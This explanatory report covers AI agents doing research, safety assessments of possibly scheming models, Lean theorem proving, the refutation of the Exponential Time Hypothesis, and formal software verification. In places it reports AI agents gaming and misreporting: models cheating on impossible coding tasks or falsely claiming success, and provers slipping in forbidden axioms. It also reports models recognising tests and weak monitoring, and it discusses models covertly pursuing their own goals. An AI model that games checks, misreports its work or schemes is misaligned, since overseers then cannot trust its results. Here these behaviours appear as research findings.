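Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in these experiments, did badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model's data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

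They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and even started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failure to five weaknesses:

- **Judgment.** The agents tested promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and then presented the weak negative results as findings.
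- **Creative problem solving.** When AI reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better study.
- **Backtracking.** One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left, but it spent them on a paper arguing that the detector it was looking for could not exist.
- **Awareness of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
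- **Following instructions.** Both papers were over the page limit, and the agents ignored rules about how long to explore. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

Only some of these weaknesses have to do with missing automatic checks. The agents broke the page limit even though a program can count pages. The first three weaknesses are closer to the problem of fuzzy tasks, because a researcher needs a sense of what good work looks like to know when to start again.

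The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. AI might therefore be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could train agents on AI reviewers' verdicts. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or just rejects everything.

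Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same weaknesses, except that this agent spent its money too fast. METR (2026) noticed something similar in June when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

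Newer models do better, but still not well enough. Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work, including planning research projects, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026 the best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks (Hong, 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poor judges of whether their research is finished.

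### Errors that reviewers miss

The experts who graded the agents' two papers could tell that the work was bad, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work that looks good and is wrong. They consider a developer that uses today's agents to help make its next model safe. Before releasing that model, the developer needs an overall safety assessment, defined as an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents don't intend to sabotage the research.

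Nobody can safely give a dangerous model real power and wait to see what it does, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason. For example, suppose that each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing a scheming model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would make them all fail, the chance is about 1 in 10. An assessment that ignored this possible shared assumption would understate the risk about a hundredfold, even if each study were sound on its own terms.

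Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research may be harder to spot.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, and this optimization pressure discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. An automatic score on hidden data, like the one Chen and colleagues used, avoids some of this pressure, but fuzzy tasks have no such score.

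Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The tricks that surprised Wen and colleagues are some evidence for this concern, though the researchers did find them.

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may have the same blind spots. In the experiment on ten failures, 98% of the methods against sycophancy relied on the same basic technique. Wen's agents also concentrated on a few approaches unless the researchers gave them different starting points. These results are evidence of similar ideas, which don't necessarily lead to similar errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, which human researchers also read.

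AI could produce so much research that connections between studies become hard to see and reviewers feel pressure to hurry. But agents could also repeat important experiments with different methods. The net effect probably depends on how much of the agents' work goes into checking results.

Finally, safety methods for future superhuman AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

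Current error rates don't settle the argument about undetected errors, because they include only cheating that somebody caught. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Those tasks can't be completed honestly, so the 2.4% in Chen's experiment is probably closer to what happens in ordinary research with a score.

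Researchers could test the argument indirectly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge to measure how often non-experts approve wrong answers and which review methods help them. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. The five reasons make it plausible that AI-made errors are harder to spot, but until someone runs such tests, we don't know by how much.

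### The comparison with other sciences

Biologists and physicists also make fuzzy judgments, and their fields have made great progress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in his April 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, a year before Bowkis and colleagues published their argument. He notes that companies want to automate many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, from business strategy to cancer research, so they have strong economic reasons to find ways to evaluate it. Difficulty evaluating results can also slow the research that makes AI more capable.

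Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, a clear measure such as a benchmark score improves or doesn't. In normal science, researchers have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly think and argue, and they may never find out who was right. He believes much alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of evaluating such work.

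The experiments since then partly fit this picture. Agents excelled when the goal was to raise a numerical score, but failed at two projects that look like normal science. Experts easily recognized those failures, however. Carlsmith's optimism depends on this ability, because developers can keep improving the agents if people can reliably tell good work from bad.

He thinks this reassurance is limited, because a wrong judgment about a powerful AI system may do more harm than one in physics, and the automation of other sciences may come too late to help. He also accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest, for example by testing whether debates between AI systems help people recognize false claims.

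Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing, but they argue that a developer may discover an error in its safety assessment only after releasing a dangerous model. So the disagreement is largely about whether tests on weaker, safer models can expose the important errors in time. Carlsmith's plan has an advantage because it needs AI researchers only about as good as the best human experts, and people are better able to check the work of such AIs than that of a superintelligence. Even so, someone must eventually judge whether the results still apply to the next, more capable model.

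### Judging whether a model is safe

Companies already have to make such judgments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case that harm from misaligned models is unlikely on eight main claims, several of which have subclaims. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. No program can check these estimates. The claims may also share weaknesses of the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several claims at once.

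Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

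A second review, with much more access to internal data, also ended in partial disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review assessed the models of July 15 and appeared on November 5, so outside experts took almost four months to publish a judgment, and it left the threshold question open.

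## Theorem proving

Of the five fields, theorem proving comes closest to research that agents can do entirely on a computer, because a proof checker often needs only seconds to check a proof. By comparison, METR took almost four months to publish its judgment of Anthropic's risk estimates.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write theorems and proofs as code. AI companies mostly use one called Lean. The following Lean code states and proves that adding any whole number to zero gives the same number:

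```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line is the claim that 0 + n equals n for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on). The rest is a proof by induction, which shows that the claim holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. The case of 0 needs only a calculation, and "rfl" makes Lean check that both sides are equal. In the last line, "ih" is the assumption that 0 + k = k. The proof regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1 and replaces 0 + k with k, which leaves k + 1 on both sides.

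Commands such as "induction" and "rw" are shortcuts that Lean expands into a complete proof made of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects each step. A bug in a shortcut can't get a false theorem past the kernel, because the kernel checks the expanded proof. For the same reason, a proof that passes is as trustworthy from a language model that guesses a lot as from a careful professor.

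### Proposing, checking and repairing

When Lean rejects a proof, the agent can use the error messages to repair it. For the theorem above, a model might first try "rfl" as the whole proof. That would work for n + 0 = n, but Lean rejects it for 0 + n = n. Lean defines addition by counting down the second number, which here is the unknown n, so Lean has nothing to calculate. The model might then try induction and prove only the case of 0. Lean then displays what remains to be proved, 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and the assumption 0 + k = k. The model now only has to find the regrouping step.

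Agents use the same loop for research problems, which need much longer proofs. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service where users submit Lean files with the word "sorry" wherever a proof is missing. A language model tries to fill the gaps while a pool of Lean programs checks its attempts. The loop may not need to be much more elaborate. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with Lean, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Eureka*, a basic loop of generating and checking proofs solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

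Agents can try to cheat here too, for example by adding the theorem they must prove as an axiom. The benchmark *Formal Conjectures* (2026) therefore counts a solution only if the kernel accepts it without forbidden axioms. This check is reliable only if the kernel has no bugs, and the benchmark's documentation mentions one exploit that has since been fixed. Checking can also be slow. In tests of another automated prover, *h1* (2026), every attempt at one Erdős problem exceeded Lean's time limit.

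### What a proof costs

Mathematicians need no samples or instruments, and most of the earlier theorems they build on are already online. The main cost of automating their work is computing power.

Easy proofs are now very cheap. *Eureka* reports a cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, on a benchmark drawn from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students. Open research problems cost more. AlphaProof Nexus cost a few hundred dollars per problem, according to The Decoder, and *Formal Conjectures* reports a cost of up to $100 per problem for a development version. Most attempts fail: AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, including two that had been open for 56 years, and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. If each attempt cost $300, whether or not it succeeded, the average cost per solved Erdős problem was about $12,000.

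The older AlphaProof could use up to 500 days of one Google AI chip on a single problem, after about 180,000 chip-days of training, according to *NanoProof* (2026). At a dollar an hour, the 500 days would cost $12,000.

Some famous problems have taken far more computing. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI's agents showed that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or stop making sense after a finite time. Lean confirmed the proof. The work took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to The Next Web, or roughly a century of combined running time. When Anthropic set Claude to work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, its first 650 ideas all failed. A human mathematician could spend a career trying that many. On a second try, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half and found a new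 lower bound.

### The results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made no publishable progress on more than 90% of them. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Lance Fortnow, who studies the difficulty of computational problems, wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

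In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. According to the conjecture, any space that matches this sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no kinks in either direction. The model constructed a space that matches continuously but not smoothly. Trying every possible matching is impossible, so the proof uses an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. The invariant differs between the new space and the ordinary sphere, so no smooth matching exists.

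Lean checked one such counterexample (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026), which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't cover the companion papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many of these spaces. OpenAI also gave another proof of the main result, based partly on earlier work by the mathematician Kim Morrison, but didn't provide a Lean version of it. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) published a plan for writing one and invited readers to have their own AIs work on it.

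*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the overall pace. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The annual rate rose more than 60 times, from less than one to 64. Some of this speed-up may be temporary, because AI agents are working through a backlog and the problems they can solve will go first. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding them.

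### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some theorems show that a task is easier than people had assumed. This is a problem for security, which often depends on a task being too hard for an attacker.

The 3-SAT problem involves n two-position switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. There are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but the growth would stay exponential.

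In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH, both with Lean proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (word fragments that the model writes) and no human input. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

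time ≤ 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.36 for 10^100. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only above 10^10000 variables, more than anyone could ever write down. Fortnow expects the new method never to beat the solvers that engineers already use, as he writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

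#### What the refutation means for encryption

The refutation doesn't break any encryption system. The new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). If P equaled NP, most encryption would be breakable, at least in principle.

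The algorithm also works only for 3-SAT and its close relatives, in which each rule involves a fixed number of switches. Computer scientists can translate many other problems into 3-SAT, but Fortnow points out that the translation can add so many variables that the advantage disappears. Translating the search for a cipher's secret key into 3-SAT also adds variables, for the cipher's intermediate steps, so the new bound gives no reason to think that solving the 3-SAT version would be faster than guessing keys. The widely used RSA system never depended on ETH, since mathematicians have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time.

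The refutation removes support for other claims of hardness. Researchers had used ETH and a stronger version, which is now also false, to argue that no fast algorithm exists for many other problems, such as finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. These claims may still be true, but they need new arguments, as do any security claims that assumed ETH.

The refutation also weakens a common reason for believing that a problem is hard, which is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for it. Bill Gasarch lists this among his own past reasons for believing that several problems are hard in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Encryption relies on the same evidence. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that nobody has proved that the problems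 underlying encryption are hard. People had failed to refute ETH for 27 years, so their failure to break a cipher is now less reassuring.

#### A result that does concern encryption

A month later Anthropic published a result about encryption. Governments are replacing today's systems with "post-quantum" ones meant to withstand future quantum computers. Some of these rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems far faster than experts had thought possible. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that we can no longer consider them hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm is too slow to use even on a good quantum computer. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that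 the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three companion papers support the security of lattice-based systems.

The US National Security Agency then urged organizations to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the warning to separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic. The findings concern weaknesses in current encryption, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). Government agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, official deadlines for the switch run to 2035, so organizations may need years to remove a weakness that an AI can find in weeks.

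### Deciding what to prove

Researchers who verify software can use easily generated proofs directly once they have specified what the program should do. Alignment theorists try to establish mathematically when an AI system will act as people intend, but they often don't know what statement to prove.

A theorist who wants to prove that a training method produces models that don't deceive their users must first define deception. If the definition is "stating something false", a model could meet the standard and still mislead people by telling them only the truths that favor one conclusion. An agent might prove the theorem overnight, and Lean could correctly verify the proof, but users would be no safer. The theorem's assumptions can also be unrealistic. If it assumes a model with unlimited computing power, it may not apply to any model that a company could build.

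Lean can't catch either mistake, because the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. The problem is milder in ordinary mathematics, where a specialist can compare the Lean statement with a published conjecture. An alignment theorist has no original to compare with. Even in mathematics, the comparison takes time, and four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems. Many established problems also have yet to be translated. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, of which only 1,939 have a Lean statement.

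Alignment theorists also need to understand a proof well enough to judge whether it applies to real systems, and this can take much longer than checking it. Impagliazzo, who co-proposed ETH, called the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. He and his colleagues helped produce a clearer version before publication and plan further review meetings into 2027. Others posted simpler proofs within days, so the time needed to understand a result varies a lot. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical uses for the October 6 results but expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas behind them.

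Fast proofs should help theorists choose better definitions. If an agent can show within an hour that an obviously deceptive model would satisfy a proposed definition of honesty, the theorist can drop the definition before building months of work on it. But someone still has to make the fuzzy judgment that the model is deceptive. If theorists spend half their time on such judgments and agents do everything else instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 2, compared with more than 60 for famous conjectures.

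## Formal verification of software and AI systems

Like an alignment theorist, an engineer who verifies software must choose a statement to prove. The engineer's choice is usually easier, because people can describe fairly precisely what a sorting program or a file compressor should do. But engineers still often make mistakes in this choice, and getting it right takes up a growing share of the work now that agents can easily write many proofs.

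### Specification, program and proof

Suppose a programmer wants code that sorts a list of numbers. To verify the code, the programmer has to write a specification and prove that the code meets it. A careless specification might require only that the output be in increasing order. The following Lean code defines a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, then proves that the program meets this specification:

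```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that each number in the output is less than or equal to every later one. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so Lean accepts the proof, even though the program is useless.

A correct specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain every number exactly as often as the input does, so each list has only one correct output. If the specification required the same numbers but ignored repeats, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Even the correct specification doesn't limit running time, so a program could meet it and still be too slow to use.

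### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, the proof usually took the most work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the minimal core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at about two person-years to build seL4 and 20 to verify it. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of the program.

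If agents had done all of the verification, the project would have taken two person-years instead of 22, an 11-fold reduction. If people had still needed to spend two of the 20 years of verification writing a specification, the project would have taken four person-years, a reduction of only 5.5-fold.

By mid-2026 agents could write very difficult proofs without help. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a library of theorems for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single Iris proof can take an expert days. The researchers deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, and kept the statements. The agent tried to prove the lemmas without internet access, and could revise each proof up to 30 times using the proof assistant's error messages.

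The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of running time, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 318 theorems in another library, of which earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues respond that its proofs differ from the published ones except in trivial cases. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that had no Lean proof yet, although experts had already proved much the same mathematics in another language.

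People had done part of the work by dividing the theory into lemmas. The 72 Lean lemmas covered the same material as 49 larger ones in the original library. The agent's first-attempt success rate was 90% on the smaller lemmas but 76% on the larger ones, so an agent that has to find its own intermediate steps has a harder job. Agents still fail at some proofs even when they have both the program and the specification. The best of eight agents succeeded on 73% of the 159 such tasks in the *AutoSpec* (2026) benchmark.

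Slides from Lean (2026) quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's encryption library SymCrypt, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The slides also describe a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move, in which Claude handled repairs and routine cases while people supplied the new proof strategies.

Some agents also choose what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) presents a GitHub system in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. On three codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the system's value than the number of theorems, because agents could prove many theorems that don't matter to the software's users.

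### How well agents write specifications

In one 2026 study, 98.8% of the specifications that agents wrote were valid, but in another only 56% were. These results seem to conflict on whether agents can write good specifications.

The higher figure comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), which tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem describes a single function in ordinary language. Over several runs, the agent wrote at least one valid specification for 98.8% of the problems. A specification counted as valid if the agent, after comparing it with one written by a person, judged it a reasonable reading of the description. The researchers inspected the agent's reasoning and found it reliable.

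CLEVER's official test is stricter. The agent has to prove that its specification is equivalent to the human one, and it managed this for only 41.6% of the problems, mainly because 80 of the 161 human specifications contained errors. CLEVER's creators agreed about the errors after reviewing the findings. Fifteen of the specifications used "P and Q" where they needed "if P, then Q". For example, no program can meet the specification "the list is not empty and the result is its largest number" when it is given an empty list. Other errors made the specification too weak, and these were harder to notice because a program could still meet it. Claude's agent proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications.

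The 56% figure comes from a test on harder problems. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model read each report and the project's code, then wrote a specification for the repair. Three AI auditors tried to show that each specification was wrong, for instance by finding a faulty program that met it. On average across three verification tools, 56% of the specifications passed this audit.

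One report described a plotting library cutting off part of a histogram. A correct specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could draw an enormous box and still satisfy the specification. The agent's most common failure was also an omission, but usually a larger one. It would specify one function correctly and ignore others that the repair also needed. Such omissions affected 42.5% of its specifications.

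The 98.8% and 56% figures come from different tasks and different scoring, so the gap between them doesn't mean that agents got worse. A CLEVER problem describes one standalone function, whereas a bug report may be vague and involve several files. The CLEVER figure also counts the best of several attempts, and the agent judged its own work, while Ma and colleagues used auditors whose job was to find faults. The 56% figure is the better guide to how well agents verify real software, though it too depends on the judgment of AI models.

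Scoring methods can make a large difference even on similar problems. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 164 problems from HumanEval, the collection on which CLEVER is based, and the best model of late 2025 scored only 28%. A specification counted only if it accepted a long list of correct input-output pairs and a model proved each acceptance. But even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model completed the proofs for only 30% of them. The low score is probably due more to the models' weakness at proving than to their specifications.

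Good specifications also help agents program better. The agent in Ma's experiment fixed 85% of the bugs without a specification, 95% with a correct one and about 85% when it had to write its own. Part of the gain came from learning which code to edit, but about 7 of the 10 percentage points remained after Ma and colleagues accounted for that. On these tasks, the agent was limited more by working out exactly what a repair should achieve than by writing the repair or proving it correct.

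### Tests and old code as specifications

Engineers can sometimes avoid writing a new specification by reusing an existing test. Many open-source libraries come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds random data to the library to see whether it crashes. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem describe how they turned such harnesses into theorems for 123 libraries. Lim and colleagues explain the process:

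1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software generates a theorem stating that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. A Claude agent tries to prove the theorem, and a proof checker verifies the result.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

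The agents found hundreds of bugs, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, three times the length of seL4's, but people hardly need to read it because the checker has verified it.

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order. In their example, a library lets other programs read data in pieces, and the harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. If there are 64 bytes of data and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second request should return the remaining 24. But the library compares the request with the total size instead of with what is left, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. An attacker might be able to use such an error to see private data. The proof about the harness would be correct but would miss the error, because the harness never reads twice.

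Lim and colleagues studied 29 libraries and found that the harnesses used only 22% of the available functions on average. They had agents write broader harnesses that allow any legitimate order of calls and use 89% of the functions. The theorems about these broader harnesses are harder to prove because each proof has to cover call sequences of any length. The team has released these theorems as open challenges.

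Another approach is to require only that a function never does anything the programming language forbids. Short handwritten specifications for Rust's standard library covered only a small fraction of it when progress leveled off around October 2025. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that a tool that generates checks for every eligible function then covered about ten times as much.

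When a program is translated into a new programming language, the old program can be the specification. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models produced verified translations of 97% of 1,276 statements this way. The method carries over any mistakes in the old program, so it is most useful when people already trust that program.

### The trusted base

A proof also relies on things it doesn't prove, such as the proof checker, the compiler and the processor, which together form its trusted base. A test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, shows why this base matters.

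Ten AI agents had built this version in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.) In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know about the proofs, and asked it to find flaws. The agent ran the code on about 106 million test inputs.

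The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, but it computes this sum with a number that returns to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a malicious file sets n to 2^64 − 1, the sum becomes 23, and the runtime tries to put far more data into the reserved space than it can hold. Attackers can often use this kind of error to take control of a program. No proof about zlib could have revealed it, because every such proof assumes that the runtime works.

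The agent also found a flaw in the part of the program that opens ZIP archives, which the builders had never verified. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The results are encouraging overall, because both flaws were outside the proofs and fixing the runtime protects every Lean program. However, the trusted base can be much larger than a single runtime. Lim and colleagues note that Anthropic's proofs about the 123 libraries rely on mathematical models of a processor and of Linux, so the proofs hold on a real machine only if it behaves as modeled.

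The program that people run can also differ from the one that was verified. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, has a verified model in Lean, but the production version is in Rust. To catch differences, its developers compare the two on about 100 million random tests every night, according to AI Engineer (2026). Random tests can miss rare differences, a weakness of testing that formal verification is supposed to remove.

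Buyers may find it hard to tell how much a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a collaboration to verify all the core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. In a later analysis on an Ethereum Foundation site, Cody Gunton found that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but he also described known limitations and newly discovered gaps.

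### Verifying AI systems and their effects

Engineers can use the methods described above to verify some of the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the code that stops an agent from reading other users' files. The model itself is much harder to verify. For some small neural networks, researchers can prove that a slight change to an image won't change the network's answer. But nobody knows how to write "this model won't deceive people" as a mathematical property of the billions of numbers that make up a model.

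*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes focusing on an AI system's effects on the world. The approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

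Suppose an AI designs the controller for an insulin pump. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin. The specification requires blood sugar to stay above 70 milligrams per deciliter, because lower levels can be dangerous. The verifier has to prove that, according to the model, the controller never gives a dose that would lower the patient's blood sugar below 70.

The main argument for this approach is that tests can't cover every situation, and a capable AI might behave well only when it recognizes a test. A proof covers every situation in the world model. If a proof checker has accepted the proof, people also don't need to trust the AI that designed the controller. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later funded a research program on the approach, Safeguarded AI. Proofs have become cheaper since 2024, which makes the verifier more practical, but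 the approach still needs a world model.

Critics consider the world model the main difficulty. Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. For example, an insulin pump's model might assume that one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50. A proof could then show that two units will leave a patient who starts at 200 with a level of at least 100. If this patient's level actually falls by 70 per unit, it will drop to 60, which is dangerously low, even though the proof contains no error.

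A world model can include uncertainty. The engineers could assume that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by anything up to 70 and prove that the controller is safe across that range. But the controller could then give a patient whose blood sugar is 200 at most about 1.9 units, compared with 2.6 under the original assumption, and many patients would get less insulin than they need. To narrow the range safely, someone has to measure how patients respond.

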